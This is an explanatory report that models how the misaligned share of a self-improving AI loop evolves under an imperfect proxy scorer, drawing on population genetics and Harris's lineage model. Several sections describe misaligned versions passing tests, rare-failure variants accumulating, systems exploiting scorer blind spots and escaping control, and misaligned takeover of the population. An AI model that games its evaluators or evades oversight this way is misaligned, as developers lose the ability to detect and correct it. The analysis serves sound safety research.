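# How the share of misaligned behaviour changes when self-improving AI is judged by an imperfect score

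## The self-modification loop and what its scorer can see

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which then helps to build the next. The idea is decades older than the first systems able to attempt it. By 2026 it had become ordinary research practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of papers posted online up to 17 October of that year, counted 114 studies that had built such a loop, run it and claimed an improvement.

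Researchers judge a self-improving AI's changes by a score that rarely matches exactly what they want. Some fraction of the system's behaviour is misaligned, meaning that it goes against the developers' intentions. When the system changes repeatedly and a flawed score determines which changes are kept, that fraction might fall to zero, settle at some level, or grow until most of the behaviour is misaligned.

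*When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, leaves open whether misalignment would grow if AI systems built their own successors. Favaro and Clark write that "the rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" in that scenario, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. But they also write that models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to solve alignment problems that people have not solved, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. They add that people may never build the tools that would show which path they are on. Clark told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that society needs ways to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and in line with human intentions.

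In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal had already stated the pessimistic half of this as a definite claim. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even when each modification has to look aligned on fixed but unreliable metrics. They expect whether the hypothesis holds to depend on quantities such as how often a modification does damage and how often that damage goes undetected.

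### One round of the loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and the program around it, which holds its instructions, tools and memory. Suppose the developers of one such agent want code that is correct, secure and easy for other people to maintain. They have a test suite, and they let the agent rewrite its own program. One round of this self-modification loop goes as follows.

1. The agent goes through the logs of its failed tasks and changes something in its own program.
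2. The changed agent works through a set of coding tasks, and the test suite checks what it writes.
3. If the changed agent passes, it replaces its parent. If it fails, the parent stays.
4. The next round starts from whichever version is now in place.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent identifies the habit, proposes a standing instruction to run tests before submitting, tries out the new version on held-out tasks, and adopts the instruction if the results are good enough. The instruction then stays in the program and later versions inherit it. This lets changes accumulate, which they could not do if each reminder applied to only one patch.

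*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) gives a formal rule for the keep-or-drop step. Let $\Theta_{t-1}$ be the version in place before round $t$ and $\widetilde{\Theta}_t$ the candidate. The paper calls whatever accepts or rejects candidates the gate. If the gate accepts, then $\Theta_t = \widetilde{\Theta}_t$; otherwise $\Theta_t = \Theta_{t-1}$. Under this rule, the developers' wishes affect the outcome only as far as the gate's verdict reflects them.

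*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind, which started from one simple coding agent and ran 80 rounds of self-modification. Performance on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The system's keep-or-drop rule is looser than the one above. A new agent enters an archive as long as its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system then picks parents from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children so far. The benchmark thus sets each agent's fitness, in the biological sense of how much it contributes to the next generation.

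Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in these agents. They warned that if benchmarks leave out properties people care about, such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They also pointed out that the loop could in principle produce safer agents if the evaluation criteria included safety. So the same loop can lead to either of the two futures in Anthropic's essay, depending on what the score includes.

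### The true objective and the proxy score

The true objective is what the people running the loop want from the system, whether or not they can measure it. The scorer judges each version of the system. Here it is a test suite, but in other loops it can be a person, another AI, or a reward model (a network trained to predict how good an output is). The number or verdict it gives is the proxy score. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that "better" in self-improvement always means better according to some evaluator. In nearly all of those papers, the evaluator is fixed and outside the system, as in the loop described here. A system that can also change its own scorer raises further problems.

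*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, directly compares coding agents' test results with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. METR took code changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have screened for solvable tasks. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the limits of what the agents can do, but it shows that a loop selecting on these tests would have kept a good deal of work that the maintainers did not want.

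### Random mistakes, consistent bias and missing measurements

A scorer can be wrong at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that depends on nothing about the task or the output except whether the output is correct. An example is a flaky test that fails one run in twenty, whatever the program. With this kind of noise, the error rate stays the same however the system changes, because the errors have no pattern for the system to learn.

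Random scoring errors can still do harm. Gao and colleagues tested a "greedy" gate, which accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of validation tasks. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were inferior, meaning that they scored lower than the current version when the same scoring function was averaged over all tasks. The figure therefore doesn't measure any difference between that function and what people want. Some of these errors occurred because the samples were small, so a worse version could score higher by chance. The rest came from reusing the same validation tasks every round, which favours versions that happen to suit those tasks. A gate that required statistical evidence before accepting an update reduced the share of inferior updates to 2.78%.

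With consistent bias, the scorer's error depends on some property of the output, and it can make the scorer too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that are too strict because a programmer wrote them to validate one specific change, so they always fail correct solutions that work differently. A test suite is too lenient if it never tries an empty input, because it then passes programs that crash on one. Egashira and colleagues stress that a model may learn to trigger such errors or to avoid them, so the scorer's error rates can change during training. A rate that looked tolerable at the start may not stay tolerable in later rounds. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They also found that rules that match a final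 answer against a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while AI judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

The scorer also never measures some parts of the true objective. The test suite may check a program's output without error and still not test whether the program is secure. Running the same tests more often or checking the output more accurately will not help. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical case in which AI judges graded answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A weak judge made more and more mistakes in applying the rubric as training went on. A strong judge applied it well and showed no such trend, but the rubric itself was wrong. When other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

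These kinds of failure can be hard to separate in practice. METR's rejected code changes probably include some bugs that the tests missed and some working code that nobody would want to maintain. The distinction is still useful because each kind of failure needs a different fix: more samples, better tests of the same property, or tests of a property that wasn't tested before.

### Pass rates, Youden's index and the relative pass rate

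The misaligned share, $p$, is the fraction of behaviours, or of system versions, that fail the true objective. Every failure counts equally, so a clumsy variable name would add as much to $p$ as a deleted database if both fail the objective.

Two probabilities describe how the scorer treats good and bad items. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it passes a good one, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it passes a bad one. The models combine them in two ways:

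$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}.$$

The difference $J$ is Youden's index, from medical statistics. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe the checkers that score a model's answers during training. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, one that does no better than chance has $J = 0$, and one that passes bad answers more often than good ones has a negative $J$. The ratio $w$ is the relative pass rate, and at $w = 1$ misaligned versions pass as often as aligned ones. The scorer helps when $J$ is above zero, which is exactly when $w$ is below one.

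Beyond that, they can disagree a good deal, as the table shows. The first four rows are invented. The last two are measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected. One is of an AI judge marking answers to mathematics problems, and the other is of a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which the experimenters tested on artificially corrupted wrong answers.

| Scorer | True positive rate | False positive rate | J | w |
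|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite of the coding agent | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| A much stricter suite | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| A suite that favours bad versions | 30% | 90% | −0.6 | 3 |
| AI judge, mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 0.03 |

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate agents are misaligned. The first suite passes 72 of the 80 aligned agents and 6 of the 20 misaligned ones, so the misaligned share among the survivors is 6 in 78, or about 8%. The stricter suite passes only 24 aligned agents and 2 misaligned ones, which gives the same share, although its $J$ is only a third as large. AceMath-7B-RM has almost the same $J$ as the first suite, but its relative pass rate $w$ is ten times lower. Which of the two numbers matters depends on the loop. Where survivors refill a population, $w$ determines how the misaligned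 share changes. In the reinforcement learning that Rad and colleagues study, where a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, $J$ determines whether that share rises or falls.

METR's figure of one half is the fraction of passing changes that were bad, not the false positive rate, which is the fraction of bad changes that pass. Very different suites could produce the same figure. The first suite in the table would produce it if three quarters of the candidates were bad, and a far more lenient suite that passed 90% of good and bad changes alike would produce it if half were bad. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)* finds that weak test suites in actual use accept too much but on average still separate right from wrong, which puts them well inside the region where $J$ is positive.

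That verdict is about correctness, and the same suite can have different pass rates for different properties. If secure and insecure programs are equally likely to work, a suite that tests only whether programs work will pass both equally often. Its $J$ is then 0 and its $w$ is 1 for security, however good it is at catching bugs.

### Where the share can end up

Scoring usually removes some misaligned versions each round, and modification can create new ones. The misaligned share is at a steady state when it stays the same from one round to the next. If removal and creation balance at 5%, the share stays at 5%, though the misaligned versions in round 50 may differ from those in round 10.

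A steady state is stable if the share of misaligned behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance. An unlucky round might push the share from 5% up to 8%, but it would sink back over the following rounds. If the steady state were unstable, the share would keep moving away from it. For example, if any share below 30% shrinks and any share above 30% grows, then exactly 30% is an unstable steady state. Chance would soon move a real loop off 30%, and the direction of that move would determine whether the share then shrank or grew, so in practice an unstable steady state is a threshold.

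In a takeover, the share of misaligned behaviour rises to one or close to it. This outcome can also be stable. Once no aligned versions remain, even a good scorer has none to select until a modification happens to produce one. A share of zero can last only if modification never turns an aligned version into a misaligned one.

The models define the share of misaligned behaviour differently. For Rad and colleagues, $p$ is the probability that a single model answers a given prompt badly, and training shifts that probability up or down. In an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, it would be the fraction of stored agents that are misaligned. A value of 5% could therefore describe one agent that misbehaves in one of every twenty tasks, or twenty agents of which one always misbehaves. Someone who deploys the first agent will get a little misbehaviour, whereas someone who picks one of the twenty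 at random will probably get none but has a 5% chance of getting the agent that always misbehaves. Selection also works differently, because training can reward or penalise individual answers while an archive keeps or drops whole agents. An agent with a useful new editing tool and a bad habit therefore passes both on to its descendants.

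## Two types of system, an imperfect test and a steady error rate

The simplest model of the eventual misaligned share has a large population of versions, each either aligned or misaligned. In each round, the scorer removes some versions, and copies of the survivors replace them. Modification then makes some aligned versions misaligned and some misaligned ones aligned. Population geneticists have studied this kind of process since the early twentieth century to work out how common a harmful gene will become, and they call the result mutation–selection balance. Applied to AI, the standard calculation illustrates what would happen if a self-modification loop's error rates never changed.

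### One round of the model

Let $p$ be the misaligned share at the start of a round. Misaligned versions pass the scorer $w$ times as often as aligned ones, where $w$ is the relative pass rate, so their share among the survivors is

$$p' = \frac{pw}{pw + 1 - p}.$$

The inflow rate $\mu$ is the probability that modifying an aligned version makes it misaligned. The repair rate $\nu$ is the probability that modifying a misaligned version happens to make it aligned, for instance because a rewrite deletes the instruction that caused the trouble. After modification the share is

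$$p_{\text{next}} = p'(1-\nu) + (1-p')\mu.$$

In the earlier example with $w = 1/3$, scoring cut the share from 20% to 7.7%. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\nu = 0.03$, modification then raises it to 8.4%, and the next round starts from that share.

### Steady states at different pass rates

A scorer with $w = 1$ does not distinguish the two types, like the test suite that did not check security, so only modification changes the misaligned share. The share stops changing when as many versions become misaligned as get repaired, which happens at $\mu/(\mu+\nu)$, or 25% for the rates above. It approaches this level from any starting point, even a fully aligned population, because each round closes 4% of the remaining gap.

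Without repairs, the misaligned share keeps rising. The aligned share falls by 1% of its current value each round, so a population that starts fully aligned is about 39% misaligned after 50 rounds and 95% after 300.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) observed drift of this sort in a tiny language model. The model reproduces by writing out a text that contains the code and training data for its offspring. In one lineage the text included 100 questions with their answers, but Hintze selected only for copying accurately and with few resources. After 300 steps, the model answered 84 questions correctly, down from 100, and 26 of the 100 lines had mutated. An inflow rate of about 0.1% per line per step would produce that many mutated lines. In another lineage Hintze selected for skill at a block-catching game. The game score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 within 107 steps, while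 a mutation in the copying code doubled the resources needed to make a copy. Fitness in this lineage did not take those resources into account.

When $w$ is below one, scoring pushes the misaligned share down while modification pushes it up. Suppose there are no repairs. Scoring divides the aligned share by $pw + 1 - p$, and modification multiplies it by $1-\mu$. For the share to stay the same, these two quantities must be equal, which gives

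$$p^* = \frac{\mu}{1-w}.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$ and $w = 0.9$, the steady state is 10%. It is stable, so a share of 5% rises to 5.5% in the next round and a share of 20% falls to 19.2%. The steady share is ten times the inflow rate because such a weak scorer takes many rounds to remove a bad version.

The formula gives a misaligned share of 100% at $\mu = 1 - w$. At that inflow rate or higher, aligned versions disappear, even though they still pass more often than misaligned ones. When $w$ is above one, misaligned versions pass more often and take over at any inflow rate. With $w = 3$ and $\mu = 0.01$, a population that starts fully aligned is 56% misaligned after five rounds.

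The table gives the steady states for an inflow rate of 1%.

| Relative pass rate w | Misaligned share without repairs | With a repair rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.5% |

Repairs make little difference when the scorer is good, but a large difference when it can barely distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour. The scorer's strictness doesn't affect the outcome as long as $w$ stays the same. Random scoring errors move $w$ towards one, which raises the steady state. In the reinforcement learning that Rad and colleagues analyse, by contrast, noise changes the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as $J$ stays positive.

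### A loop that keeps only one version

These formulas assume that many versions compete for places. The coding agent described earlier keeps only one version at a time, so in each round a misaligned candidate replaces an aligned parent with probability equal to the inflow rate $\mu$ times the false positive rate. With an inflow rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 30%, that probability is 0.3% per round, which gives a 14% chance of at least one such replacement within 50 rounds.

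Without repairs, an agent that becomes misaligned stays misaligned, because no aligned competitor is left to displace it. Any scorer that sometimes passes a misaligned candidate will therefore let the agent become misaligned eventually, as Clymer and colleagues' drift hypothesis holds, and a better scorer only delays this. If modification also repairs 3% of misaligned versions and the scorer passes 90% of the repaired ones, the probability that the agent is misaligned settles at 10%.

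*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes the biological counterpart. When population size times mutation rate is far below one, no balance forms, because each mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. The steady state $\mu/(1-w)$ is therefore a prediction for large archives of agents and is of little use for a single line of successors.

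### Eigen's error threshold

The point $\mu = 1-w$ is the simplest case of the error threshold. Manfred Eigen discovered the threshold in 1971 while studying how self-copying molecules could have evolved at the origin of life. Eigen and Peter Schuster later used the word quasispecies for the mixture of mutants that a population of these molecules settles into. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) shows that their theory is mathematically equivalent to mutation–selection balance. Eigen extended it to long genomes and any mutation rate.

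Bull and colleagues explain the threshold using a type's replacement rate, which is its fitness times the fraction of its offspring that do not mutate. The type with the higher replacement rate prevails. In the AI model without repairs, this rate is $1-\mu$ for aligned versions and $w$ for misaligned ones. A misaligned version can prevail despite scoring worse because modification never makes it aligned.

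The aligned share declines gradually as the inflow rate approaches the threshold. With $w = 0.9$, it is 50% at an inflow rate of 5% and 10% at an inflow rate of 9%. Beyond the threshold, the population survives because misaligned versions keep reproducing. Bull and colleagues show that there is no strict threshold if mutation can also restore the better type. If one modification in a thousand repairs a misaligned version, about 9% of versions are still aligned at an inflow rate of 10%, where the model without repairs has none.

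Eigen's original result was a limit on length. Suppose that alignment depends on $L$ separate parts of a program, and that each modification damages each part with probability $u$. All the parts survive with probability $(1-u)^L$, and aligned versions persist only if this exceeds $w$. For small $u$ the condition becomes

$$L < \frac{\ln(1/w)}{u}.$$

With $w = 0.9$ and $u = 0.001$, alignment can depend on at most about 105 parts. A scorer with $w = 1/3$ raises the limit to about 1,100. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives the same formula for early genetic molecules. Without proofreading, these molecules would miscopy between one unit in 100 and one in 1,000, which limits their length to roughly 100 to 1,000 units. For long sequences, the transition is much sharper than in the two-type model. According to *Mathematical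 Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), the mix of types beyond the transition no longer carries information about which type is fittest.

Biologists have disagreed about how general the threshold is. Wilke argued that it cannot occur if some mutations are lethal, whereas *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* concluded that it can. In the two-type model, modifications that crash the program make no difference if they are equally common in both types, because they lower both replacement rates by the same factor. As late as 2005, Bull and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated an error threshold in a real population.

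### Many types of misbehaviour

Real versions can be misaligned in many ways, and some of these are harder to detect than others. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the biological model for any number of types. Let $f_m$ be the fitness of type $m$, and let $Q_{nm}$ be the probability that the offspring of type $m$ is of type $n$. One round multiplies the list of how many versions there are of each type by the matrix $\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{QF}$, where $\mathbf{F}$ has the fitnesses on its diagonal. For aligned and misaligned versions,

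$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\mu & \nu w \\ \mu & (1-\nu)w \end{pmatrix}.$$

After many rounds the population approaches the leading eigenvector of this matrix, the mix that grows by the largest factor per round without changing its proportions. For $\mu = 0.01$, $w = 0.9$ and no repairs, this mix is 90% aligned and 10% misaligned, as before.

Suppose nine in ten newly misaligned versions misbehave often and have a relative pass rate of 1/3. The other one in ten misbehaves on one task in 10,000. If the scorer tests each version on 500 tasks, a version of this second type will pass about 95% of the time. At an inflow rate of 1%, the misaligned share settles at just under 4%, but versions that rarely misbehave make up nearly two thirds of it. A developer who estimated $w$ from newly misaligned versions would therefore overestimate how well the scorer catches the ones that have accumulated.

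The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect any imperfect control over AI reproduction to select most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. For such failures, $w$ may be close to one even if the scorer reliably catches common faults.

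The eigenvector result requires constant pass rates and mutation rates. Wilke points out that quasispecies theory does not apply when a type's fitness depends on how common the types are. That would happen in an AI loop if developers wrote a new test whenever one kind of misbehaviour became common.

### The Price equation

The Price equation separates what selection does to a population from what mutation does to it. In Harris's form, the change in the average of any property $z$ over one round is

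$$\Delta \bar z = \text{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f}, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n),$$

where $\bar f$ is mean fitness, $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ is the share of type $n$ after selection, and $z'_n$ is the average of $z$ among that type's offspring. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if versions with a high $z$ tend to have high fitness. The sum is the mutation term, and it measures how offspring differ from their parents.

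To apply this to the misaligned share, let $z$ be 1 for a misaligned version and 0 for an aligned one. The average of $z$ is then $p$, the selection term is $p' - p$ and the mutation term is $\mu(1-p') - \nu p'$. At the steady state of 10%, selection lowers the misaligned share by 0.91 percentage points each round and mutation raises it by the same amount.

If $z$ is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. Without mutation, mean fitness therefore never falls, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In a self-modification loop, fitness comes from the proxy score, so the theorem does not imply that the true objective improves. When $w$ is above one, selection raises both mean fitness and the misaligned share.

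*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) treats each mutation as a natural experiment with the parent as the control. A developer could similarly estimate the inflow rate by auditing parents and their modified offspring before the scorer removes any. The paper's causal reading depends on mutations arising regardless of whether they help, which is roughly true of point mutations in DNA. An AI system that picks its own modifications breaks this assumption, because the versions it changes and the changes it makes may differ systematically from those it passes over. The Price equation still holds, since it is an accounting identity.

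### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can also let a less fit type outcompete the fittest one. Fitness can be pictured as height in a landscape where nearby points are similar designs. Most small changes to a type on a narrow peak sharply reduce its fitness, whereas most offspring of a type on a broad, lower peak remain nearly as fit as their parents. Biologists call the success of the type on the broad peak "survival of the flattest".

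Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve in $d$ dimensions. If $f_{\max}$ is its height and $\kappa$ is the squared ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak, a population on it grows each round by the factor

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\kappa+\sqrt{\kappa^2+4\kappa}}\right)^{d/2}.$$

In two dimensions, a narrow peak of height 1 can lose to a peak of height 0.8 that is five times as wide. If mutations are half as large as the narrow peak is wide, the factors are 0.61 for the narrow peak and 0.72 for the broad one, so the broad peak wins. If mutations are a tenth of that size, the factors are 0.95 for the narrow peak and 0.79 for the broad one, so the narrow peak wins.

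In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) produced this reversal in the laboratory with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, one that replicated faster and one that suffered less from mutations. The faster population won under normal conditions, but its advantage shrank as the experimenters added more of a chemical that causes mutations. Beyond about 30 micrograms per millilitre, the more robust population won. A second chemical shifted the competition in the same direction. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes earlier experiments with self-copying computer programs that gave a similar result. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as networks evolved at a high mutation rate, which the paper also attributes to survival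 of the flattest.

Large changes could raise or lower the misaligned share. If most modifications disrupt good behaviour, a loop that makes large changes will lose the aligned designs even when the scorer ranks them first. If aligned designs withstand modification better than misaligned ones, large changes favour them, and the scorer does not have to be as good.

### Applying the limit to recursive self-improvement

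An informal argument extends Eigen's limit to recursive self-improvement in general. A system that produces its own successors passes on errors as well as improvements, so it can keep improving only while correction outweighs new errors. On this view, continued improvement depends mainly on how much of the correction comes from outside the system's influence. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, could keep improving because the rules of the game determined who won. A model that trains only on its own outputs has no such outside check and can degenerate. By the same argument, a loop near its limit may settle on a broad family of misaligned designs that resist correction, as in survival of the flattest.

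This is a conceptual reframing, not a formal result. The outside influence it relies on has no exact definition yet, and neural networks have no discrete genome or mutation rate per symbol from which to calculate a limit. The two-type model shows that aligned versions can disappear when modification does more damage than selection by the scorer can offset. This does not imply that a loop's capabilities must stop growing at the same point, since a modification can damage alignment while improving performance.

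The biological analogy is also open to doubt. Harris observes that DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it. Such design is directed and essentially one-way, so there is no reason to expect a steady state. Harris replaces the biological model with an ever-branching tree of programs. In the two-type model, this means that $\mu$, $\nu$ and $w$ may all change with each generation.

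Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people can select for docility. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry adds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. This is a fair objection to the idea that evolution must make AI selfish, but it is less reassuring when the scorer is imperfect, because breeders cannot select against a trait they cannot see.

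Directed change could make the misaligned share either smaller or larger than the model predicts. A system that looks for its own faults and fixes them lowers $\mu$ and raises $\nu$. A system that designs its changes to raise the proxy score may find faults that the scorer misses, which raises $w$. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes this kind of improvement as partly "a decision made by the system undergoing evolution".

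Even without intelligent design, a system can change its own mutation rate. In another experiment, Hintze let small language models copy and mutate their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out because damage to the copying program built up faster than selection could remove it. Twelve populations survived because, in each one, a mutation turned part of the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. From then on their offspring were perfect copies, so they avoided harmful mutations but could no longer improve.

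## Programs that design their own descendants

In Harris's April 2026 model, the possible programs form an infinite tree that grows from a single starting program, the root. Program $n$'s design habits fix the probability $Q_{mn}$ that it designs program $m$. People control only the fitness $f_n$, which is the amount of computing resources that program $n$ receives and determines how many offspring it has.

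Each generation follows from the last by the same matrix rule as in the biological model, but every child program is one step further from the root of the tree than its parent. Even an exact copy counts as a new program. After $t$ generations, every running program is exactly $t$ steps from the root, so the population cannot settle into a fixed mix of programs. Properties such as its average fitness or the misaligned share can still settle, but this is not guaranteed, because later designs may be unlike any earlier ones.

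### Lineage exponents

A program's lineage consists of the program and all its descendants. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of the lineage $s$ generations after one unit of program $n$ starts running. Each generation multiplies this size by the lineage's average fitness at the time, $\langle f\rangle_n$. The lineage exponent is the long-run growth factor per generation:

$$Z_n(s) = \prod_{t=0}^{s-1}\langle f(t)\rangle_n, \qquad g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

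A lineage's exponent is the long-run geometric mean of its average fitness. If that average alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage quadruples every two generations and its exponent is 2. In some lineages the average fitness swings over ever longer periods, so the geometric mean has no limit. For these, Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent, the highest and lowest values to which the running geometric mean keeps returning.

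A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's. Suppose one unit of program $n$ leads, after $k$ generations, to an amount $c$ of program $m$. The lineage of $m$ is part of the lineage of $n$, so

$$Z_n(t+k) \ge c\, Z_m(t).$$

Taking the $t$-th root of both sides makes $c$ irrelevant for large $t$, so $g_n \ge g_m$. The exponent measures the potential of a program's best branches. A poor design choice can leave a descendant with less potential than its ancestor, but no descendant can have more.

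The same growth factor can be calculated for any trait, such as misalignment, by adding up all the programs that have it. Harris's takeover criterion compares the programs that have a trait with those that don't. If one group's lower exponent exceeds the other's upper exponent, the first group's share of the population tends to one. For example, a group that starts as one program in a thousand and grows 10% faster per generation than the rest makes up 93% of the population after 100 generations. The extinction criterion compares a trait with the whole population. The trait dies out if its upper exponent is below the root's lower exponent.

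When two groups have the same exponent, one may still die out, or both may persist. If one line of programs always has fitness 1 and another has fitness $t/(t+1)$ in generation $t$, both have an exponent of 1, yet the second line shrinks to nothing. The two-type model without repairs also produces a tie when the inflow rate is below the error threshold. Aligned versions keep producing misaligned ones, so both groups grow by a factor of $1-\mu$ per generation and both persist. Above the threshold, the misaligned group grows by the larger factor $w$, and the takeover criterion applies.

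Harris illustrates the exponents with a binary tree. Every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than its parent and one less fit, and the size of the change halves each generation. The root has fitness 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and theirs have 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. A program in generation $t$ has the exponent

$$g_n = f_n + 2^{-t},$$

which is the fitness its descendants would approach if every later change were an improvement. The root's exponent is 2, as is that of its fitter successor, while the less fit successor has an exponent of only 1. The fitter successor's lineage makes up 50% of the first generation, 75% of the second, 90% of the third and 96% of the fourth. The same thing then happens within that lineage. A single step down at any point lowers the exponent below 2 for good, so only programs whose ancestors all took the upward step have descendants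 in the long run.

In this tree, the fittest program of a generation also has the best prospects, but real agents are less predictable. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The scores these systems use to choose parents had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with the best score that any of an agent's descendants later reached. An estimate that pooled the descendants' test results, leaving out the branch with the best descendant, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 on two benchmarks, with more weight given to estimates based on more tests.

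Wang and colleagues built a search method on this estimate. It found an agent that solved 56.7% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine after the same number of test runs. A descendant's best score and a lineage exponent both show why a loop might keep a mediocre agent, though they are different measures.

### Why fitness can fall

Selection acts only on programs that exist. In the tree, an excellent program may design only poor successors, and it is not carried into their generation to compete with them. For example, if every program in generation $t$ has fitness $1/(t+1)$, selection has no effect because all programs in a generation are equally fit, and average fitness falls towards zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is then zero and the mutation term is negative in every generation.

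Harris considers two conditions that prevent such a collapse. The weaker one, $\eta$-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program can meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its own successor. Under $\eta$-preservation, the long-run geometric mean of the population's average fitness is at least $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the least upper bound on the fitness of all programs that the root can lead to.

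If we start with a program of fitness $f_n$ and follow only the offspring that are at least as fit as their parents, this part of the lineage grows by a factor of at least $\eta f_n$ per generation. The program's lower exponent is therefore at least $\eta f_n$. The root's lower exponent is at least as high as any descendant's, and some descendants have fitness arbitrarily close to $f^*$, so the root's lower exponent is at least $\eta f^*$.

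With $\eta = 0.1$ and $f^* = 2$, the floor is only 0.2. It applies to the long-run geometric mean, so average fitness can fall below it in single generations. In one of Harris's examples, a main line of programs always has fitness 1 and sends a fraction $\eta$ of its offspring to the next program in the line. The rest start side branches. Branches that begin in one generation have zero fitness, and those that begin in the next have fitness $b$. The side branches also preserve only a fraction $\eta$ of their offspring. When $\eta$ and $b$ are both one half, the population's average fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625, and its geometric mean is 0.5, which equals the floor.

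### Locked copies

Under the stronger condition, $\eta$-locking, every program has at least probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Harris proves that if $\eta$-locking holds and reachable fitness is bounded, average fitness converges to $f^*$ and almost all programs end up with fitness close to it.

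The proof applies the takeover criterion. With $\eta = 0.1$, $f^* = 2$ and a threshold of 1.9, the first group is all locked programs with fitness above 1.9. Some program above the threshold is reachable, and its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 per generation because they lose no offspring to redesign.

All other programs form the second group, which multiplies by at most 1.9. Those with fitness of 1.9 or less have at most 1.9 offspring per unit. An unlocked program above the threshold can have up to 2 offspring per unit, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the first group, so at most 1.8 remain in the second. The first group therefore takes over. The argument works for any threshold between $(1-\eta)f^*$ and $f^*$, so average fitness comes arbitrarily close to $f^*$.

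Under these conditions, locked programs also take over the population, and the programs that still design anything new become a vanishingly small minority. Something similar happened by accident in Hintze's twelve surviving populations, whose offspring had become perfect copies, but their fitness stayed where it was when mutation switched off. In Harris's model, the unlocked minority keeps searching for improvements, and each one it finds can be locked in turn.

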